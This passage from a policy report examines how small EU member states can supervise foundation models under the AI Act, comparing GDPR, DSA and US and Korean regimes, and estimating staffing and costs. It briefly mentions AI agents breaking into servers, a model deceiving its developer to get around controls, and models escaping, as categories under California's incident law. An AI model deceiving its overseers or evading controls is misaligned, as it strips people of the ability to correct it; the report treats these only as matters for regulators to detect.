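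These cases support a single intake desk, a triage form, a contact list and a yearly exercise. The contact point's shared desk for model questions can do this work, so a country does not need another body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) begins its framework with the policy goal of the reporting system. It is enough for a national office to aim to get each report to an authority that can act on it, usually within a day.

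**The triage form** should fit on one page, and the caller should be able to leave most of it blank:

| Question | Why the desk asks |
|---|---|
| Is it still happening? | An ongoing attack goes to the cybersecurity team at once |
| What harm has it done, and to whom? | The type of harm determines the deadlines and the other authorities to call |
| Does it involve personal data? | The data protection authority may have to know within 72 hours |
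| Which product, model or developer was involved, if known? | This decides whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises it |
| Why do you think AI was involved? | Some attacks that look like the work of an agent will turn out to be ordinary crime |
| What records do you have? | Logs may be overwritten within days |
| Whom have you already told? | The desk avoids duplicate letters and sees who is missing |
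| May we share your name and your account? | A company may fear for its reputation |

A company can use the same form when the incident happened at its supplier. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, asks what a deployer should keep in such a case. A bank whose chatbot runs on the affected model could start by recording the model version, the dates it used that version, and every message from the developer about the incident. The desk should also accept reports of near misses, although nobody has to file them.

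**The desk's contact list** needs to name a person and a deputy at the AI Office, the cybersecurity team, the police, the data protection authority and the main regulators, with numbers that somebody answers at weekends. It also needs to include the large developers' security contacts and EU representatives. The developers need one address in the country for incidents that affect its companies or public bodies. The office should send them this address directly and ask for a reply, because a developer in a hurry may not search a government website.

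The Australian case is good evidence for such an address, which costs almost nothing to set up. The evidence for the rest of the desk is weaker because it comes from a handful of incidents, most of which outside researchers or the companies themselves made public. No country has yet shown that a national desk speeds up a case at the AI Office.

**The yearly exercise** can take half a day. On a Friday afternoon, someone outside the desk poses as a developer and sends a message to the desk's public address, saying that one of the developer's agents entered a ministry's server a month ago. The organisers time how long the message takes to reach the ministry, the cybersecurity team and the contact at the AI Office, whom they have warned in advance. They could also send a second message that falsely blames an AI agent for an ordinary break-in, to see whether the desk checks the evidence before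 it writes to a developer.

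## What other regimes show

The GDPR relies on a lead authority in a company's home country, while the Digital Services Act has the European Commission supervise the largest platforms. Both laws have produced enough cases to show where enforcement stalls under each arrangement. Outside the EU, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws on the most capable models. These laws differ mainly in what developers must publish and who receives their incident reports.

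### Data protection: the home country leads

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since May 2018. People filed about two thirds of these with another country's authority, which passed them to Ireland's. By the end of 2025, the Irish authority had concluded 79% of the total, leaving about 400 open. It received 315 that year and concluded 208, so the backlog grew.

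Formal inquiries move more slowly. The authority had 87 open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border, and it issued ten final decisions that year. At that rate, the open inquiries would take more than eight years to finish. They will probably take less time, because the authority also issued 92 provisional decisions in 2025, and many of those should soon become final. Its largest decision of the year, a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending users' data to China, ended an inquiry that had begun in September 2021.

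Even with 295 staff and a budget of €29.1 million in 2025, the office reports that its response times suffered as new cases of all kinds rose by 45% to 16,160. Many people had used AI tools to write their complaints, which made the files longer and sometimes led to invalid requests. A national AI office can expect the same, which is another reason to keep its complaint form short.

EU legislators have responded to the delays by setting deadlines. Under Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, an authority must normally finish a cross-border investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for particularly complex cases, according to *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. Simpler procedures have a 12-month limit. *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, by Matheson, another Irish law firm, says the rules cover only cases that start after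 2 April 2027. They will therefore not apply to any of Ireland's 87 open inquiries, and the first 15-month deadlines will not expire until summer 2028.

The AI Act avoids this bottleneck, because supervision of a company's models or products does not depend on where the company is headquartered. But when a small country reports a developer's own chatbot to the AI Office, its case joins a queue it does not control, much as it does when the country forwards a complaint to Dublin.

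### The Digital Services Act: the Commission leads

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises platforms and search engines that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. It had designated 24 such services by the end of 2025. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), an overview by a professor of EU law. OpenAI therefore answers to the Commission for ChatGPT under both this law and the AI Act.

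The companies pay for their own supervision through a yearly fee. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the fees charged in 2025 at €54.8 million, to cover the following year's costs. Every company paid on time, although eleven court cases over the fee were still open. Despite guaranteed funding, the Commission recruited 80 people in 2025 later than planned and spent €15.7 million less than forecast.

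| In 2025 | Irish Data Protection Commission | European Commission, largest platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 295 people at the end of the year | About 138 full-time equivalents |
| Money | €29.1 million from the state budget | €42.6 million, from fees on the companies |
| Caseload | 87 open inquiries | 19 proceedings opened since 2023 |
| Final decisions | 10 | 1 fine and 1 set of binding commitments |
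| Total fines | €531 million | €120 million |

The figures show that a central supervisor with a large budget can still produce few decisions. They do not show which body is more efficient, because the Irish staff also deal with thousands of domestic complaints and data breaches, while the Commission's team works on a few very large cases under a newer law.

Its cases have not been quick either. The €120 million fine against X came after a two-year process, according to Alaphilippe's *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026). The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026, about 19 months after opening proceedings, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. A case against Meta over fraudulent advertisements has taken longer. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and reached only a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, according to the European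 Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The Meta case also shows how yearly risk reports can help a supervisor spot problems that a single report would not reveal. The Commission compared Meta's first four reports on Facebook and Instagram and found that the risk of scams had stayed largely the same, which suggested that Meta had not learned from experience.

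Outsiders see less of the Commission's reasoning. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission did not publish its decision against X, and that a committee of the US House of Representatives released it instead. The AI Act's duty to publish decisions on AI systems should help, but a national office that sends a case to the Commission should still ask for the reasons as well as the outcome.

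#### The national half was late

The Digital Services Act also gave each country until 17 February 2024 to appoint a digital services coordinator, which supervises smaller platforms and takes complaints from users. Estonia, Poland and Slovakia missed the deadline, and Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal appointed coordinators without giving them the necessary powers, according to the European Commission. In May 2025, the Commission took Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the EU's highest court for applying the law incorrectly (Euronews).

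Poland took more than two and a half years to name a digital services coordinator. Its president signed a law in September 2026 making the telecoms regulator the coordinator, Telecompaper reported in *UKE to serve as digital services coordinator in Poland*. Two months later he vetoed a further law, for the second time, because he feared that the authorities could use it for censorship. That left Poland as the only EU country whose coordinator cannot block illegal content, according to Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień*.

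The Commission could still supervise the largest platforms in the meantime. But users lost out, because they are supposed to be able to complain about a platform in their own country, and so did researchers, who need a coordinator's approval to get certain data. The same could easily happen under the AI Act, because many countries were also late in naming their AI authorities. A government whose full AI bill is stuck in parliament could first pass a short law that names the authority and lets it take complaints, and leave the disputed powers for later. Poland's experience shows that this is possible, but also that the law granting the remaining powers may not follow.

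### Should supervision be central or national?

The Commission reopened this question in November 2025 with the AI Omnibus, which proposed to give the AI Office sole responsibility for developers' own chatbots and for AI in very large platforms.

#### The case for one expert supervisor

The European Commission's main argument was about duplicated work. Its presentation to member states, *AI Omnibus* (2025), estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time equivalents for its new tasks, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. If member states kept the tasks, they would need 117 in total, or a little over four each.

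The Commission produced this estimate in support of its own proposal, so the exact saving is doubtful. Some saving is plausible, because ChatGPT is largely the same product in every member state and 27 teams would each have to learn how it works. Four people would also be a large share of a small country's AI staff.

Uneven enforcement is another reason to centralise. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites the GDPR as evidence that differences between national approaches could endanger the rule of law. The paper is about schemes for trying out new AI systems, but the same problem applies to overseeing foundation models, because a company could face strict supervision in one country and almost none in another.

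A central supervisor can also defend its decisions through long court cases. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged the Commission's decision to treat them as very large platforms. Peers reports that they lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. An authority with two lawyers would struggle to defend one such case, let alone several at once.

#### The case for national authorities

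Many governments did not want to give up control. Italy, Germany and others asked to limit the Commission's new responsibilities, divide the work more clearly and keep sensitive areas under national authority, according to the news service MLex. The proposal also met resistance in the European Parliament. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes the proposal as the Commission's attempt to regain control over how the Act is put into practice.

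There are good practical arguments for national oversight. A national authority's staff speak the language in which people complain, know the local companies and can defend an order in a court whose rules they know. In 2023, Italy obtained changes to ChatGPT within six weeks, far less time than any fine under the Digital Services Act has taken.

Independence is a harder issue. National authorities must be independent, but the AI Office is part of a Commission directorate and has no separate legal status. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it does the work of an agency without the autonomy. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements with the countries where most large developers are based, so a government could reasonably worry that other interests might influence a case.

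Rost argues that having many national authorities can also help because others may compensate if one fails. This applies to a recruitment tool on sale in ten countries, since any of the ten can investigate it, but not to ChatGPT, because no national authority can take over a case against OpenAI if the AI Office does not act.

#### The replies

The Commission responded that the independence requirements for national authorities do not apply to the AI Office, because it has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one. It added that it already enforces competition law without a separate agency. This response addresses the legal objection but not the worry about political pressure. Publishing decisions and explaining refusals would do more to address that worry.

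The reply to the argument about closeness to users is that national authorities still oversee most products and the AI Office still depends on them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Office needs help from national authorities to take coercive measures in their countries.

The governments won part of the argument. The Council, which represents them, narrowed the AI Office's remit but gave it stronger inspection powers, similar to those in competition law, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final law left areas such as banking and medical devices to national authorities. But some governments were not ready to use the powers they wanted to keep. Germany asked for more time to set up national supervisors, or for a pause before the Commission took late countries to court, and Ireland supported considering this, according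 to comments the Council published.

In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, rejected the whole reform. On supervision, they objected mainly that equality bodies and similar institutions must now rely more on market surveillance authorities to get documents, which could cause delays. They wanted the Commission to help countries fund and train their authorities before it changed the law. The EU's data protection bodies asked for their own role to be explicit, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. A national office can reduce delays in sharing documents by agreeing with the equality body to hand them over within a set number of days.

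The evidence fairly strongly supports central supervision of models and the largest chatbots, because such cases need expertise and legal staff. There is little evidence that central supervision is faster. A small member state should therefore leave investigations of large developers to the AI Office, but keep its own complaints desk and the ability to act quickly under other laws. It can also lend staff, as countries already do for platform supervision, where seconded national experts made up about 12 of the 138 full-time equivalents on the Commission's team.

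### Published safety plans in California, New York and South Korea

The other regimes are most useful on disclosure. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare the policies of seven countries and the EU. They warn that a binding rule and a detailed voluntary guideline can address the same problem but create different duties, and they assess only what the policies provide on paper. Japan, for example, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure rather than penalties for companies. The American and Korean laws go further:

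| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer reports its safety measures to the government |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | None in the Act |
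| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won, or less than €20,000 |

**California's SB 53** applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publish any significant change with the reasons. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken its security if published, but it must describe the kind of information removed.

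This goes further than the EU's Code of Practice, which gives the public a summary at most. It also lets outsiders check a company against its own promises. In February 2026, as Fortune reported, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage and that the safeguards were not required for this model. The dispute shows that a small non-profit can do a check that would otherwise fall to a regulator, and that vague wording makes the check much harder. It does not show that OpenAI broke the law.

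Incident reports in California go to an emergency agency that already handles fires and earthquakes. Members of the public can also submit reports. The agency keeps the reports confidential and must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027, so there are no official results yet.

The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met the rule on deception. A national office should therefore not assume that no models escaped in a year when California's summary reports no incidents.

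**New York's RAISE Act** has similar publication duties but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to the Californian law. The act is not yet in force, so there are no results to assess. It gives oversight to the state's financial regulator, which already has investigators and experience supervising large companies.

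**South Korea's AI Basic Act** is broader. It requires labels on AI-generated content and sets rules for AI in sensitive areas such as health care and recruitment. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for responding to incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it is not yet clear whether the law's small penalties would influence a large developer.

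#### How much of this a small country can use

A member state that copied these laws by requiring developers to publish their frameworks would risk a conflict with the AI Act, which sets common rules for models across the EU. It may also have less bargaining power. California is home to many of the leading developers, New York is a market they are unlikely to leave, and South Korea has large technology companies of its own. A developer might delay a product in Malta rather than write a separate document for that market.

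OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models in Europe as in California, so a national office can add their published Californian frameworks and model reports to its public register at almost no cost. It can then compare a developer's promises with what local companies and testers observe. The national office can ask the AI Office, which holds the fuller European version, about any mismatch. This is the best-supported lesson from abroad, because it needs neither new powers nor the developer's cooperation.

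California's choice of who receives incident reports also carries over well. The state gave the job to an existing agency rather than create a new one for rare emergencies. A small member state could likewise have its national cybersecurity team, which already has people on call, answer the AI incident line at night and at weekends. The AI office would take over on the next working day. There is no record yet of how well this works in California, but the alternative, a separate weekend rota for an office of three or four people, is hardly realistic.

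Publication saves an office work only if developers publish the facts it needs. EDRi points out that the AI Omnibus shortened the public entries for systems that a company uses in a high-risk area but has itself classed as not high-risk. These entries no longer have to explain the classification or name the countries where the company sells the system. An inspector in Riga who finds such a system in the database will therefore have to ask the company whether it is sold in Latvia.

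### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its agencies use older powers. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had issued subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency had begun investigating possible violations of consumer law that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

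Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) explains that the agency is using its general power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

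If a company tells customers that it tests its products thoroughly but does not, the statement may be legally deceptive, whatever the technology. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading claims that are likely to affect what people buy. National consumer authorities can enforce that law without proving a breach of the AI Act or waiting for the high-risk rules to apply.

A small country's consumer authority could not easily repeat the American investigation. The FTC can question executives based in the United States, while a European authority may have to write to a subsidiary that knows little about how the parent company tests its models. The FTC had not announced any findings by early December, so the case shows that a regulator can use older law to open an investigation, but not yet that it can use that law to get a product changed.

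A narrower version is more realistic. Suppose a developer promises on its Estonian website that its chatbot "gives accurate advice on Estonian tax law", and the national AI office tests the chatbot and finds that a third of the answers are wrong. The consumer authority can ask the developer to prove the claim or remove it. For that case, the authority needs a dated copy of the web page, the test questions and the answers, none of which has to come from the developer.

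## Staff, skills and money

A public register, an intake desk and a yearly chatbot test all take officials' time. How much of this work a national AI office can do depends on how many people it employs, what they know and what other duties the law gives them.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 70 requires each country's authorities to have enough money and permanent staff, with expertise ranging from AI and cybersecurity to fundamental rights. Consultants can add to this expertise, but an office that relied on them for all of it would probably break the rule. According to the European Commission's page on the article, each country must also review its skill and resource requirements every year.

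Countries must report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025 and the next are due on 2 August 2027. Few countries, if any, appear to have published their first report.

The first round of national reports on resources may not have told the Commission much. In June 2025 it sent every government guidance on what to report, titled *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The annex has more than a page of questions about how each country chose and empowered its authorities, but only one sentence on resources, which repeats the wording of the Act. One country could answer with a list of posts and another with a paragraph saying that its staff were sufficient. The reports also had the same deadline as the naming of the authorities, so most countries had to report on the staff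 of bodies they had not yet appointed.

Without waiting for a better form, a government can make its 2027 report more useful by listing each authority's filled and vacant posts, its staff's expertise, the number of staff who work on foundation models and its yearly spending. Vacancies matter because a budget may pay for ten posts when only six are filled.

### How many people do this work

Most public figures are for the AI Office, whose staffing affects how quickly it can deal with a national request. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Only about half of them enforce the Act, while others work on subjects such as robotics. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists 71 people in the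 two enforcement units, one for compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models.

The Commission reported over 40 people in the safety unit, but The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported 36. The figures are from slightly different dates, and one may include temporary staff. The unit is small on either count. By comparison, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the non-profit METR employs 30 people and works almost only on the risks of AI agents.

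The AI Office has also grown more slowly than planned. In September 2025 it had just over 125 staff and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By the time of the Commission's reply in 2026, it had added only about 15.

| Body | Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all units | September 2025 | More than 125 | Transformer |
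| AI Office, all units | 2026, before August | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office, safety unit | 2026, before August | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office, safety unit | July 2026 | 36 | The Next Web |
| AI Office, both enforcement units | Summer 2026 | 71 | Politis |
| Germany's national body | September 2025 | 100 full-time equivalents, proposed | *Regulating AI Agents* |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | Transformer |

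The Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, if the EU budget allows. If every post is additional and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people, still well below what several critics want. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the two units. The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 for the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

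These targets are judgements, because nobody has yet measured the workload. The Commission's team for the largest online platforms had about 138 full-time equivalents in 2025, so the targets are not extravagant. The criticism continued after enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation from September, which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

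The 40 new posts the Commission plans may do little for the supervision of models. When it proposed the Omnibus, it estimated that its new tasks for AI systems would need 53 full-time equivalents, 38 of them new. If the 40 posts are largely the same as those 38, the extra people will mostly work on chatbots and platforms. A national office will then probably have to wait for help with a model, especially where the Act sets no deadline.

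National figures are scarcer. Germany's 100 full-time equivalents come from a draft law, so they do not show how many people work at the national body now. Its tasks also include a service desk for companies and a scheme for trying out new systems. Comparable figures for Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and Finland are hard to find, partly because several of these countries gave the work to existing regulators, whose budgets need not show it separately.

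Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had a budget of about €99,000 per member of staff in 2025, gives a rough guide to costs. At that rate, an AI office of four people would cost about €0.4 million a year, an office of 12 about €1.2 million and an office of 30 about €3 million. Wages are lower in many member states, but a very small office would spend more per person on rent, computers and legal advice.

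The UK's AISI is an upper limit for comparison. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cited by Transformer. It also has priority access to national supercomputers. A national office that tests chatbots through their ordinary interfaces doesn't need that much money or access to supercomputers.

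### Why hiring is hard

The most obvious problem is pay. *Regulating AI Agents* compares yearly base salaries, converted into US dollars:

| Employer | Technical staff | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 | $58,000–101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Not given |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

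The company figures are approximate because they come from websites where employees report their own pay, and they leave out shares. EU staff also pay little tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. Still, the lowest technical salary at AISI is higher than the highest at the AI Office. The two public bodies pay lawyers about the same. A public office competing with other public bodies therefore needs to raise pay mainly for technical posts.

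Short contracts are another obstacle. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call for candidates for the 40 posts, offers a one-year contract that can be extended to a total of six years. An engineer with a permanent job may not want to move to Brussels on those terms. Those who do must leave within six years unless they find another kind of post, and they take their knowledge of past cases with them.

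The hiring procedure is slow. Candidates had to register in the EU's recruitment database and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes free, the Commission searches the forms and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Someone who applied in September could wait four to fifteen months for a post in 2027, and might not get one. Transformer reports that candidates in earlier rounds took other jobs while they waited.

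Only EU citizens can apply, and they must know two official EU languages. There is also political pressure to balance nationalities, although András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European specialists. Many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam and Barcelona to Brussels.

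Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to look outside its own staff for a lead scientific adviser, arguing that a respected scientist would help attract others. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025. By summer 2026 the Commission had appointed an outside candidate, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, as chief scientific adviser.

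### What has worked

AISI hired much faster. Less than three months after it was founded, its staff had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to Petropoulos and Reddel. The institute treated recruiting such people as a measure of its own performance. It could pay more than civil service rates, employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, and avoid much of the usual government procedure.

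It is hard to tell which of these freedoms mattered most, because AISI had all of them at once, as well as a large budget. It is also a research body, and some specialists may prefer testing new models to writing legal decisions. But the AI Office attracted good people too. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024, and the Office's safety unit hired from Google, Oxford and AISI itself. In the other direction, at least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025.

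A national office has some advantages over Brussels in hiring. It can offer a permanent job in the candidate's own language and country. Offices in France, the Netherlands and Spain are also close to cities where specialists already live. If national rules allow it, an office can pay a supplement for one or two technical posts. Raising one salary from €60,000 to €90,000 would use less than a tenth of the €0.4 million budget of a four-person office, though colleagues on the normal scale may resent it.

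Hiring faster costs even less. A ministry can get approval for the post, the salary and the interview panel before it advertises, and promise applicants a decision within six weeks. Starting early in 2027 would help, because the Commission will be recruiting from the same small pool of candidates that year.

There is good evidence that low pay and slow procedures put off technical candidates, but little on how much any single remedy would help a small country. An office should therefore not make plans that depend on hiring an exceptional engineer.

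### Which skills an office needs

The four job profiles in the AI Office's call suggest that oversight needs more than engineers:

| Profile | Work at the AI Office | Similar work in a national office |
|---|---|---|
| Operations specialist | Sorts incoming messages, follows up and notices missed deadlines | Runs the intake desk |
| Paralegal | Keeps case files, tracks deadlines and drafts letters | Maintains the register and the log of complaints |
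| Legal officer | Investigates possible infringements | Prepares reasoned requests and orders to companies |
| Technology specialist | Tests models and analyses evidence | Designs tests and examines a product's records |

Three of the four roles do not require a technical degree. Paralegals need a diploma in a field such as document management or public administration and two years' experience. Legal officers need two or three years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, and some knowledge of the AI Act. Many market surveillance authorities already employ product safety lawyers, and training one of them in AI is likely to be quicker than recruiting from outside.

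The European Commission divides the technology specialists into ten groups. Three would be useful in almost any national office: auditors who check systems against legal requirements, software engineers who can read a product's logs, and social scientists who can design experiments and surveys. The AI Office also wants experts in the inner workings of models, the protection of model parameters, specialised chips, and risks such as biological weapons. A small country would rarely need these experts.

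An office of four could employ one person from each profile, with the lawyer or the operations specialist as its head. Its main weakness would be having only one technical specialist, because it could lose its ability to test anything when that person left. A second official should learn to run the yearly test, and the technical specialist should write down each method in enough detail for a successor to repeat it.

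### Other duties that need the same people

Foundation models are only part of a national office's work. The largest competing project is likely to be the regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new systems. Each country must have at least one sandbox and give it enough resources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024). The deadline was August 2026, but the Omnibus deal moved it to 2 August 2027 (Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*).

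*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts that sandboxes will need a great deal of staff time, as similar schemes for financial technology did. Officials have to supervise each participant closely and involve other regulators, such as the data protection authority. They also need technical, legal and fundamental-rights expertise. The Act requires an office to keep up with demand for its sandbox, so it can't limit the work by keeping the sandbox tiny.

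Sandboxes benefit few companies. The same article cites a World Bank review which found that advice centres can help far more small firms. The Act does not let a country replace its sandbox with an advice centre, but countries can run a sandbox together or join an existing one. A country can also give the work to another body, as Czechia did with its standards agency. Staff at the financial technology sandboxes that 19 member states already have could share their experience.

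An EU-level sandbox will not remove this burden soon. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission expected the first one to open in 2028 and to take only certain categories of systems.

From December 2027, national offices will also have to deal with incident reports and investigate high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment. The sandbox deadline, the next report on resources and the date by which older models must comply all fall four months earlier, on 2 August 2027. A government that waits for the 2028 budget to pay for new staff will therefore hire them too late.

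### An illustrative staffing calculation

How many people does the work on foundation models need? The calculation below is an illustration, and an office should replace its assumptions with figures of its own. One person works about 1,500 hours a year, after holidays and sick leave. The other assumptions are:

- **Register:** 25 models at 16 hours each. Two officials spend four hours each on the checklist, and the other eight hours go on comparing their answers, writing to the developer and updating the entry.
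- **Intake desk:** two hours per report or complaint, plus 50 hours a year for the contact list and the yearly exercise.
- **Reasoned requests:** 120 hours each, or about three and a half weeks of one person's time.
- **Behavioural test:** 250 hours for 300 questions and four chatbots. Writing the questions takes 100 hours, collecting the answers 20, scoring them 72, and analysing and publishing the results 58.
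- **Cooperation with the AI Office:** five hours a week for 44 weeks, including preparation for the AI Board.

Larger offices will usually serve larger countries, so they receive more reports and send more requests in this example:

| Hours a year | Office of 4 | Office of 12 | Office of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Reports and complaints | 600 (300 reports) | 1,800 (900 reports) | 6,000 (3,000 reports) |
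| Contact list and exercise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reasoned requests | 480 (4 requests) | 960 (8 requests) | 1,440 (12 requests) |
| Behavioural test | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Cooperation with the AI Office | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **3,680** | **8,360** |
| Equivalent in people | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Share of the office's hours | 33% | 20% | 19% |

The smallest office spends a third of its time on foundation models, because some tasks take as long in a small country as in a large one. The register, the test, the exercise and cooperation with the AI Office together take 920 hours in every country. That is 15% of a four-person office's hours and 2% of a 30-person office's.

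The next table adds the rest of the office's work. It assumes that management, training and reporting take a fifth of all hours, that a sandbox takes 600 hours to run plus 600 for each of four participants, and that an ordinary product investigation takes 150 hours.

| Hours a year | Office of 4 | Office of 12 | Office of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 6,000 | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| Management, training and reporting | 1,200 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
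| Work on foundation models | 2,000 | 3,680 | 8,360 |
| Its own sandbox | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Left for investigations | 200 too few | 7,720 | 24,640 |
| Number of investigations | 0 | 51 | 164 |

On these assumptions, an office of four cannot run its own sandbox, do all the work on models and still investigate products. If it joins a neighbour's sandbox and contributes 600 hours, it has 2,200 hours left, enough for 14 investigations. An office of 12 can do everything on the list and has time for 51 investigations a year, which is not many for a country with thousands of AI products.

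#### Which assumption matters most

The total for the four-person office depends on several guesses. This table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption | Range | Hours for work on models |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and complaints (300) | 100 to 1,500 | 1,600 to 4,400 |
| Number of reasoned requests (4) | 1 to 8 | 1,640 to 2,480 |
| Hours per reasoned request (120) | 60 to 240 | 1,760 to 2,480 |
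| Models in the register (25) | 10 to 50 | 1,760 to 2,400 |
| Hours for the behavioural test (250) | 150 to 500 | 1,900 to 2,250 |
| Weekly hours with the AI Office (5) | 2 to 10 | 1,868 to 2,220 |

The number of reports affects the result most, partly because it has the widest range, but it would also have the largest effect if each assumption were doubled. The upper figure of 1,500 is possible even in a small country if a popular chatbot fails and the news covers it. Ireland's data protection authority received more than ten times that many new cases of all kinds in 2025. With 1,500 reports, the work on models would take nearly all the time that four people have left after management and training.

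Better sorting would help more than another member of staff. If 1,200 of the 1,500 reports concerned the same fault, and an official needed 15 minutes to add each one to an existing file, those reports would take 300 hours instead of 2,400. The total would fall from 4,400 hours to 2,300. The complaint form should therefore ask for the product and the problem so that staff can group similar reports quickly.

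A vacancy can set the office back as much as a busy year. If one of the four posts stays empty, the office loses 1,500 hours, more than it would save by dropping the register, the test and the reasoned requests combined. This is another reason to hire a competent generalist quickly if the ideal specialist does not apply.

### What a small office can share or borrow

The calculation moderately supports a small country having a core staff of one or two people for foundation models and getting outside help for the rest of the work. The hours are assumptions, but the fixed tasks would burden small offices most under almost any plausible figures. Some kinds of sharing save much more time than others.

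Dividing the register is the easiest way to share the work. If five countries each check five of the 25 models, each country needs 80 hours for its checks. Adding national details to all 25 entries, at two hours each, takes each country another 50 hours. Each country's total is therefore 130 hours instead of 400, plus any time needed to agree on a common method.

**Buying or running tests together** saves less when the tests cover local rules, because each country still has to write its own questions and score answers in its own language. That work takes 172 of the 250 hours, so even if sharing eliminated the other 78, the saving would be under a third. Joint purchase makes more sense for a technical test that is the same everywhere, such as checking whether a recruitment tool sold in ten countries ranks women lower than men. One country could sign the contract, and the others could share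 the cost and the results.

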